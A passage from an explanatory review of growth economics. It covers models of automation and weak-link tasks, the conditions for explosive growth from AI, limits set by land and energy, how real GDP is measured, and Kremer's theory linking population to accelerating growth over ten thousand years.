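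The first simulation also requires enough investment. If m is high relative to investment, the economy runs short of machines before it runs short of people. Labour's share of income then falls to zero, and the result is the AK economy. Aghion and colleagues credit Pascual Restrepo with working out when machines are scarce enough to limit output.

Better machines alone cannot make growth accelerate for ever in this model. As long as m is constant, growth can't permanently exceed m/(1−ε) plus the growth rates of the workforce and of workers' own productivity. An explosion requires automation to speed up. If m rises without limit but is finite on every date, at most a Type I explosion can follow. A Type II explosion requires the last human tasks to disappear by the date when output becomes infinite.

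### How automation contributed to past growth

Whether automation is likely to speed up depends partly on what has driven it so far. Jones and Tonetti studied the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and several industries over shorter periods. In their model, machines and people each have their own productivity at each task. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a person, so the switch adds nothing to output at first. The benefit comes later because machines keep getting better at the task, while people improve very little.

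They estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With ε at 0.3, this alone would make labour 1.7/0.7 = 2.4% more effective each year. The actual increase was 2.3%, which leaves at most −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources of progress. Statisticians had already removed the gains from education from the 2.3% figure. It seems plausible that a graduate without a computer is not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

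Machines, by contrast, improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Since capital earned 35% of income on average, the improvement counted for 35% of its size:

growth of productivity = −0.1% + 0.35·3.6% = 1.2%

Jones and Tonetti measure automation's contribution by asking what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Spending on the machines' tasks would have fallen almost to nothing, as in Baumol's pattern, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. In a similar exercise for industries, stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated half of the productivity growth in retail and software, but only 20% of it in computer manufacturing.

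The weakest part of this accounting is its estimate of when tasks were automated. No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises published material. It listed 100 or more essential tasks for a sector and estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. For private business, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

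In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the main finding largely disappears. The instructions also limited the list to tasks that people already did in 1950 and treated later inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so the list leaves out work with no 1950 counterpart, much of which people still do.

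The accounting also assumes that the tasks machines take over are, on average, those that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti justify this by Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines. The results are sensitive to ε. Without automation, at least 57% of productivity growth would have disappeared if ε is 0.1, and 134% if it is 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen.

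### Three possible futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation depends on research. Better ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output. A constant share of that output goes to research. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, automating a task speeds up both production and discovery.

They simulate the model with two speeds of progress. In the first, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in private business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those that make computers, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. For each speed, they consider three possibilities for the last human tasks.

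| Tasks that people do in the end | If history continues | If all machines improve like those in the computer industry | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3%, for ever | Growth rises for decades, then falls to a low rate | Growth rises faster, then falls to a low rate | 0% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite output before 2060 | About 36% |
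| None after a certain date | Infinite output, but not this century | Infinite output before 2060 | 100% |

If a few tasks always need people, output still rises a great deal before growth slows. Growth eventually depends on how fast people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may resist automation for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

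Projections based on history are almost identical for the three futures over the next 75 years. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti estimated that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything.

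If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, simulated growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The actual economy was growing at about half the simulated starting rate in 2020, so the date of 2060 means about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve this fast and is not a forecast for that year.

Output also becomes infinite when the share of tasks done by people only approaches zero. People still do some tasks at every date before the explosion, but their share falls to zero just as output becomes infinite. This is consistent with the rule that, when ε is below 1, a Type II explosion requires the weak links to disappear.

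Jones's later figures are somewhat higher. His slides from May 2026 show growth starting at 4.7% and rising to 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040 in the faster case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". If historical trends continue instead, income in 2060 is 15% above the constant-growth path, compared with 13% in the March figures.

### How close the economy is to the threshold

The middle case, in which human tasks shrink towards zero, can lead either to a step increase or to a Type II explosion. Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of feedback, Φ, that determines which. It works much like γ, the strength of the loop between ideas and capital when ε is 1:

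Φ = (1/β)·[h_L + h_K·(capital's share of income)/(labour's share)]

Here h_L and h_K are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. The ratio of income shares accounts for how much of the economy uses machines and for the extra capital people build as output rises. Jones and Tonetti set λ, the returns to adding research, to 1.

If historical trends continue, 1% more ideas make people 0.5% better and machines 4.13% better. In the long run capital earns 36% of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is about 0.57, and output per person rises by 0.5 + 0.57·4.13 = 2.9%. With β at 3, this extra output leads to 0.95% more ideas. Φ is therefore 0.95, and each round of the loop is slightly weaker than the last. If all machines improve like those in the computer industry, 1% more ideas make machines 9.96% better (h_K = 9.96),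 and Φ is 2.06.

Below 1, growth settles at a constant rate that depends on the growth of the population, n:

growth of output per person = Φ·n/(1−Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, the formula gives 19% a year. This is a huge step increase, but the economy approaches it very slowly. It also requires the population to grow by 1% a year forever. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give zero.

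When Φ is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time. Near the explosion, the economy behaves roughly like the one-variable equation with B = Φ − 1. With a Φ of 2.06 and starting growth (g0) of 4.2%, the formula 1/(B·g0) gives a date about 22 years away. The full simulation takes nearly twice as long because weak links slow the early stages.

A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to rule out an explosion. With the other numbers unchanged, Φ passes 1 if capital's long-run share of income is 38% instead of 36%, and capital already earned 42% in 2023. Φ also passes 1 if β is 2.8 instead of 3, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty in estimates of β. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti reported that Φ was above 1 even with history as the guide. By the end of March, their estimate was below 1, which changed the middle case from a Type II explosion to a step increase.

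Yet the two versions give similar results for the next few decades. Projected income in 2060 is 19% above the constant-growth path in the January version and 13% above it in the March version. The finding that growth accelerates slowly at historical rates of automation is therefore more robust than any conclusion about where the acceleration ends.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace each other

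Nobody has directly measured ε between tasks for the whole economy. Economists have instead estimated the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors that argues for an average of about 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025.

These figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms buy more of the tasks that machines already do and also automate new ones. Both responses replace labour with capital, but only the first reflects how well one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti therefore use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, at the low end of the estimates.

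The evidence that ε is below 1 is fairly strong, but a small difference in its value can greatly change the gain in output. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 19% if ε is 0.3, 50% if it is 0.5 and 158% if it is 0.7.

Young also found that effective capital per unit of actual capital had been falling in the United States, which is surprising given how much machines have improved. Automation can explain the decline, because as machines take over more tasks, the same capital is spread across more of them. Jones and Tonetti find that the ratio has fallen by 1% a year in private business since 1950. This indirectly supports a low ε, because with a high ε, using capital for more tasks would make it more effective.

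The argument that ε is below 1 in research is mostly indirect. Aghion and colleagues point out that if it were above 1, research could do without people, and ordinary growth in capital would cause an explosion under fairly general conditions, even if machines never took over another task. No such explosion has happened. This evidence comes from the instruments and computers researchers have had so far, which cannot run a research project alone.

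The formula for infinite productivity applies to research too, with s as a share of research spending. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up half of that spending and ε were 0.5, the flow of new ideas would double at first. But with β at 3, the stock of ideas would eventually be only 26% larger than it would otherwise have been. Benjamin Jones's 2025 model of AI in research leads to a similar conclusion.

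### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Most critics of the weak-link argument accept that essential tasks limit output, but they doubt that AI will take as long to automate those tasks as earlier machines did. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He writes that the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last few years. The model's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do long software projects.

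One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real research can target particular tasks. A weak link is expensive, so whoever automates it can make a large profit. As the other tasks get cheaper, more of the economy's income goes to the remaining human tasks, and the reward for automating them rises. A low ε would then slow growth at any given level of automation, but it would also push inventors towards the tasks that limit growth most.

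*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a related effect in a model where machines learn from data they collect while working. When ε is low, firms put more of their capital into the tasks where machines have the least data and perform worst. Machines then improve at those tasks, so automation keeps spreading fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, and capital's share of income rises. The model depends on machines being able to collect useful data on the weak tasks, which is harder for some work, such as negotiating a rare kind of business deal, than for driving.

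Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay the same. AI can search and combine earlier work, which might raise φ, the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. Jones and Tonetti set φ to −2. With the other historical values unchanged, raising φ to −1.8 would push Φ above 1, but by the one-variable formula output would take more than 2,000 years to become infinite. Raising φ to −1 would bring Φ to 1.43 and shorten that time to about 116 years. AI would therefore have to raise φ a great deal to affect growth in the next few decades through this channel alone.

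Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of artificial labour that grows with investment. This would make less difference than it seems to, because capital in the model can already replace people completely in any task it is good enough to do. Their effect depends on whether and how soon they can do the last human tasks. He acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

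Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, offers the most specific challenge. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. Almost all of the difference comes from its assumption that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The blog's author calculates that machines reach that level in the 2040s or later in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, and believes their model would produce much faster growth if they made that date earlier.

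The main evidence for the earlier date is METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and rapid progress on other tests of cognitive work. Extending this evidence to physical work is a large step. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long the last part of a job can take. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars competed in a 2005 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But for most of those years, engineers didn't have the general-purpose AI models that robot makers can use now.

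ε can still matter once human labour is no longer a weak link, because energy or land can be one too. Bayesian Investor goes too far in arguing that it no longer matters. If machines made everything except energy and land infinitely plentiful, and those two accounted for 10% of spending, output would rise only 2.7-fold with ε at 0.3. Any further growth would require more energy and land or better ways of using them.

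## Fixed resources, physical limits and how output is measured

Machines that could do every human task would still need land, energy and raw materials, so no real economy could follow a Type II path all the way to infinite output. One of the model's assumptions has to fail before the predicted date of infinite output, and the practical question is how large output gets before that happens.

### What a date of infinite output can tell us

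The economy described earlier starts with 2% growth and, with B at 0.5, would reach infinite output in year 100. The table shows what happens if it runs out of some resource once it reaches a certain size. The last column gives the date when an economy with steady 2% growth would reach the same size.

| Limit, as a multiple of starting output | Year reached | Growth just before the limit | Year reached with steady growth |
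|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 4.5% | 80 |
| 100 | 90 | 20% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 200% | 461 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 2,000% | 691 |

Unless the limit on output is low, its exact level hardly changes the date. If the model holds until output reaches the limit, growth becomes very fast in the decade or so before year 100, whatever stops it afterwards. But the limit can't be estimated from the model, and a low one would rule out an explosion. If the economy can only become five times as large, for example, its growth never exceeds 4.5%.

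### A fixed input in the automated economy

Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, and the only other input is a fixed amount of land, R, which earns a share ρ of income:

Y = A·K^(1−ρ)·R^ρ

If A improves at a steady rate g, output grows at g + (1−ρ)·(growth of K). Capital eventually grows as fast as output, so

growth of Y = g/ρ

Land now plays the role that labour played in the goods equation, so long-run growth is g/ρ, which has the same form as g/(1−α). With g at 1% and ρ at 5%, output eventually grows 20% a year. Without land, the growth rate would rise forever. Even a small ρ limits it, which turns the Type I explosion into a step increase in the growth rate.

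The limit from fixed land takes a long time to matter. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and output starts at a third of the capital stock. Growth starts at 2.6% and reaches about 8% after 81 years, compared with 11% in an economy that needs no land. After 187 years it is about 15%, compared with 39%. By then output is roughly 20 million times its starting level, so the economy would probably have reached another limit first.

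If machines also do research, ideas improve faster as the economy grows, and a Type II explosion is possible despite the fixed land. The condition is the one for partial automation, with ρ in place of 1−α:

[ν/ρ]·[b/(1−φ)] > 1

When ν = 1 and β = 3.1, fully automated research leads to infinite output in finite time if land's share is below 32%. If land's share is 5%, automating about 16% of the research is enough.

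In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against growth above 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive another form of the same condition, in which growth explodes if doubling every input the economy can accumulate, except ideas, raises output by more than about 60%. They think the actual increase is well above 60%, but their evidence comes from economies that were not yet short of land or energy.

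### When the fixed input is essential

Infinite output from a fixed amount of land is possible in these equations only because ε, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. If ε is below 1, fixed land limits how high output can go. The table assumes that land accounts for 5% of spending today and that everything else becomes infinitely plentiful. It shows how far output can rise and how long an economy growing by 30% a year would take to reach that limit.

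| ε between land and everything else | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 500 billion | 103 |

In reality, growth would slow as the economy approached the ceiling. After that, output could rise only as fast as people found better ways to use land.

Natural laws can limit those improvements. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem, a law of thermodynamics, limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work. A superintelligent machine could design a better power plant, but not one that exceeds this limit.

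A low ε also changes who gains from automation. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with automated goods and a good in fixed supply, such as land. Automation raises the rent on the fixed good exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. For example, if the price of automated goods halves and people buy only 50% more of them, they have more money left to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, total spending on automated goods rises and land rents fall.

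### How much room there is to grow

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. They give two estimates for energy, which imply that people could use about 1,000 times or about 10,000 times as much as they do now. The larger figure is closer to standard estimates, in which the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight and people use about 20.

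They conclude that the economy could become at least 100 times as large even if it never used resources more efficiently, which would allow explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold increase over 20 years averages only 26% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive, so the cutoff should be about 17 years.

Fast growth uses up even large resources quickly. Nachtrieb and Smith write in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew at 3%, it would increase 10,000-fold in about 310 years, compared with 66 years at 15%. Even the Sun's entire output would be enough for only about 220 years of growth at 15%.

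After that, the economy would have to expand to other stars, no faster than light. If resources were evenly spread, the amount within reach would grow with the cube of time. Its growth rate would be at most 3% a year after a century of expansion and 0.3% after a millennium. Faster economic growth would have to come from getting more value out of the same resources.

Metals could run short sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the world's copper at about 6.6 billion tonnes, more than half of it in undiscovered deposits. That would last nearly 300 years at today's rate of mining, but only about 17 years if mining grew by 30% a year. Recycling and substitutes such as aluminium would make the supply last longer, which again makes ε important.

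These figures are consistent with a large burst of growth, but they do not support infinite output. They also do not show whether the economy could exploit the remaining land and energy quickly enough for such a burst.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and give a range of odds that each would prevent it, assuming AI can do most or all human work.

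| Odds of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% each | Regulation; shortages of land, energy or capital; slow automation; AI too unreliable to use widely; GDP statistics that miss the growth |
| 1–10% each | Research harder than expected; preference for human work; no acceleration from earlier technologies; fundamental physical limits |

If the objections were independent, these odds would imply a 9–57% chance that none of them succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33–66%, if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives. They justify this higher range by arguing that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. A low ε, for instance, would strengthen several of them.

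Their argument about shortages starts from the history of world growth, which accelerated about 30-fold after agriculture began before slower population growth became an obstacle. From this single case they calculate a 40% chance of meeting another obstacle before growth rises tenfold. They then lower the estimate because today's economy seems to have more than enough returns to scale for an explosion. One obstacle is very little evidence of how often obstacles occur, so the 40% is best treated as a rough starting point.

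Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the time it takes to build factories and equipment. In their model, investment gradually catches up with the amount people save. If the typical delay is 3.3 years, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by only 18.5%. They think this effect is small enough to ignore, but it would take the economy below their own threshold. To grow by 30% a year despite the delay, the economy would have to be productive enough to grow by 60% without it.

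This kind of delay does not rule out a Type II explosion, because some investment takes effect immediately. In the one-variable equation, the delay eventually halves B. The fixed minimum delay that Ord studied has a stronger effect, because no investment takes effect until that delay has passed.

China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu can readily imagine AI doubling that peak to 30%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic, suggesting that the number of robots might double within months, at least at first, if they could earn back their cost quickly enough.

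Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Countries would agree to some limits, but the economic and military rewards would tempt them to cheat. Better software would also reduce the computing power needed to train a capable system, making limits harder to enforce. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans, and Parliament had abandoned the restrictions by the 1840s.

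The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether countries can limit their own use of a technology. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, finds it plausible that internationally coordinated regulation and slow adoption could hold growth back for two or three decades. He shares the doubt expressed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this would last, because a single country that allowed faster growth could overtake the others.

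Erdil and Besiroglu also give low odds to the objection that people may prefer human work, as chess fans do when they watch human players instead of stronger computers. If people insist on humans for 5–10% of tasks and the elasticity ε is 0.7, automating the rest would still raise output between 2,000-fold and 22,000-fold. But if ε is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in production, the gain is only 27-fold to 72-fold. Spread over 40 years, a 27-fold gain averages less than 9% a year. Their low odds therefore depend heavily on the value of ε, which nobody has measured for an automated economy.

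### How statisticians measure real GDP

Measured output may not grow explosively even if productive capacity does. To combine different goods into one total, statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each. Moulton (2003), in slides for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that before 1996 the agency valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This overstated growth in years after the base year, because the goods whose output grows fastest usually become cheaper.

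The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical economy that produces only computers and oranges, whose consumers spend half their income on each. Every year the number of computers doubles and their price halves, while the quantity and price of oranges stay the same. At first-year prices, output grows by 50% in the first year and 67% in the second. Growth approaches 100% as computers come to dominate the total, even though people still spend only half their income on them.

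The agency now calculates growth between each pair of consecutive years using both years' prices, then links the results. In the example, this gives growth of 41% every year. Over short periods, the method amounts to averaging the goods' growth rates, weighted by spending, so Baumol's pattern can slow measured growth too.

### Why measured growth could stay low

Trammell's 2025 two-good example shows how large the gap can become. At first only one good exists, and its quantity grows by 2% a year. When each person has one unit, full automation arrives and makes a second good possible. The economy's capacity to produce both goods then grows by 30% a year for 14 years. People are satisfied with one unit of the first good, so they put all the extra capacity into the second and end up with 66 units of it.

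Then productivity in the second good stops improving, while productivity in the first starts growing by 100% a year. People value each extra unit of the first good less than the last, and its price falls exactly as fast as its quantity rises. The first good therefore stays at 1/67 of spending, and real GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, although people would be worse off.

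In this example, a Type II explosion in the first good would still make GDP infinite, because the good's share of spending never falls. But if the value of an extra unit instead fell with the square of the quantity, the satisfaction people could get from the good would be limited, and even an infinite amount of it would raise real GDP by only about 3% in total.

New goods can keep this going indefinitely. In another of Trammell's models, each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, on its own date. He compares this to old books, which anyone can copy without limit while readers spend their money on new ones. By the time a good becomes unlimited, people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce, so measured growth stays at 400% a year. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) uses a constant flow of new goods to explain ordinary steady growth, without any exponential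 rise in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

GDP also depends on the order of events. Trammell imagines an economy in which food output grows by 5% a year until people invent string quartets, whose number grows by only 1%. As spending shifts to music, GDP growth slows towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than if they had never existed, even though people have the same amount of food in both cases.

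Better statistics could not fix this problem, because Trammell's examples would arise even if the agency recorded every price and quantity perfectly. The problem disappears only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions at every level of income, which is plainly untrue. Erdil and Besiroglu instead discuss measurement mainly as a matter of delays, errors and free products such as Wikipedia. They cite an estimate that counting free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

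Trammell still considers very fast measured growth a natural central case if machines can do everything. A robot economy's growth rate would eventually level off at the saving rate multiplied by the fastest rate at which robots can reproduce. An octopus can have about 250,000 offspring in a year, so he thinks growth could reach a million or more times today's rate.

Nevertheless, Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth rises more than tenfold. Besides natural resources, his candidates include historic artefacts, access to beaches and the human touch. Some of these limits exist only because GDP counts what people pay for. If a government banned the rental of beaches, measured growth could take off again, though people would be worse off. His median forecast, which takes all his uncertainties into account, is that growth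 peaks at about ten times its current rate.

Low measured growth would therefore not prove that physical production had reached a limit. Energy use or the number of robots would be better evidence. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes measuring living standards by how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which reflects how much they value the rest of their lives. By this method, lifetime wellbeing in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest that it roughly doubled. The result depends strongly on interest rates. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, the method implies that wellbeing fell by more than half.

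## Ten thousand years of growth as one continuous acceleration

For most of history, people played the part that machines play in models of automation. Extra food allowed more children to survive, so population grew with output, and more people found more ideas that raised output. This feedback would explain why population and output grew faster as they got larger. One equation with a positive B, the exponent that links growth to size, fits much of the record from 10,000 BCE to the middle of the twentieth century.

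### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* combines two older arguments. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until income falls back to the level where births only replace deaths. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

Consider a farming economy in which everyone works, so L is both the workforce and the population. The amount of land, R, is fixed, and land earns a share ρ of income:

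Y = A·L^(1−ρ)·R^ρ

With R set to 1, income per person is A/L^ρ. Better ideas raise it for a while, but population then grows until income is back at subsistence. For income to stay constant in the long run, L^ρ has to rise in proportion to A, so

growth of L = (growth of A)/ρ

If land earns a third of income, a 1% improvement in ideas eventually supports about 3% more people, who are no richer than before.

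Now suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves A by the same percentage. Everyone can use every invention, so ideas grow at a rate c·L, where c is a constant. Combining the two steps gives

growth of L = (c/ρ)·L

This is the one-variable equation with B = 1. If a population of 200 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of 2 billion grows by 0.5% a year, and the number of people becomes infinite in finite time.

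The research equation gives a more general result. If everyone counts as a researcher and machines do no research, ideas grow at the rate L^λ/A^β. Since A rises in proportion to L^ρ, the growth rate of population is proportional to L^B, where

B = λ − ρβ

B is positive if λ/(ρβ) is above 1. This is the same as the condition for a Type II explosion in the automated economy with fixed land, but with λ, the returns to adding researchers, in place of b, the share of research that machines do.

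The main difference is that a factory can turn out machines quickly, but population can't grow by more than a few per cent a year, however much food there is. Kremer shows that ideas eventually improve too fast for population to keep up, so income rises, and population growth then slows if richer people have fewer children.

The argument applies to the whole group of people who share ideas, which is usually much larger than a country. Belgium has few inhabitants, but it can use inventions from all over the world. The poverty of some very populous countries is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

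### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) were the first to fit this equation to history, in *Doomsday*, using 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They had no economic model. They reasoned that a constant growth rate suits a population whose members do not affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing. People can copy each other's inventions, so their growth rate may depend on their number.

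Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that their best fit had a B of about 1. With B at 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before population becomes infinite. Shendruk (2026) works out the doubling times in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. In 1960, population took about 30 years to double. On this fit, the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, and population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

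The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The curve predicted population well for three decades. It implied growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, and actual growth in the 1960s was about 2%. Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, but it quickly fell behind. The curve doubles between 1993 and 2010, which would have taken the world from 5.5 billion people to about 11 billion, but the actual population in 2010 was 6.9 billion.

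The date has now passed. The United Nations projected a world population of 8.30 billion for July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). Growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). The UN expects population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline (Foxen, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024).

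### Testing the link between population and growth

Kremer extended the record to a million years and tested whether growth depends on the number of people. The table shows some of his data. If B were exactly 1, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
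| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

In the rows from year 1 to 1960, growth rises 36-fold, but growth per billion people changes by only about a factor of two. The full data fit less well than these rows because they include several periods of war and plague when population stagnated or fell. Growth before year 1 was also faster than the later pattern implies. Kremer suggests this was because people were still settling new land.

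Using all 37 periods, he found that annual growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got 1.22 for the period up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11, and 1.03 with data up to 1980. Without his correction for the unequal length of the periods, estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4. The data therefore support a positive B but do not determine its value precisely.

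Growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. It averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until year 1, and 0.073% from year 1 to 1600. Three other sets of population estimates also show growth rising with population, although historians' figures for ancient times are rough and partly copied from one another.

If technology sped up by itself and population merely followed, λ would be zero. With land earning a third of income, a B of 1 would then require β to be −3, so each doubling of the stock of ideas would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate. A model without a population effect would therefore have to assume that earlier inventions suddenly became much less useful for finding new ones.

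### Regions cut off by the sea

A second test compares regions that could not share ideas. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and population density, the largest region would have had the most people, the most inventors and the fastest progress.

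Kremer compared them around 1500, just after Columbus's voyages. He also calculated the densities that the simplest version of his theory predicts, setting research productivity so that the prediction matches the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
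| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

He ranked the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

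If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. This suggests that size mattered, but large regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of this advantage from the effect of having more inventors.

The theory's numerical predictions are less accurate than its ranking. Its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure, and it matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in the main regression. Kremer attributes part of the gap to uncertain figures for 10,000 BCE, but says his simple research equation may also contribute.

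### From population to output

Population is an imperfect guide to economic growth, especially since incomes began to rise. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, produced the first series of world output covering a million years. He started from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person since 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed the same relationship held before 1820 and used population growth to estimate earlier incomes.

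He then adjusted for new goods. About three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by four. With this adjustment, world output rose 234-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with 59-fold without it.

Roodman used neither method. He argued that people before 1800 also gained from new and better goods, so an adjustment for the later period alone exaggerates the acceleration. He relied on Maddison's figures where they existed and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. In his series, GWP rises from $1.6 billion in that year to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

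For ancient times, both series estimate income partly from population. They therefore provide little independent evidence that output accelerated before reliable income figures begin.

### Adding chance to the equation

Shocks to growth have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also leaves fewer inventors, which delays later growth. Kremer's regression leaves out these effects because it treats each departure from the trend as a separate error. Roodman built a model that includes them.

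1. GWP follows the one-variable equation with losses, dx/dt = s·x^(1+B) − δ·x.
2. At every moment, a random shock pushes GWP up or down. The size of a typical shock depends on the size of the economy, through a formula that Roodman chose because it keeps the mathematics solvable.
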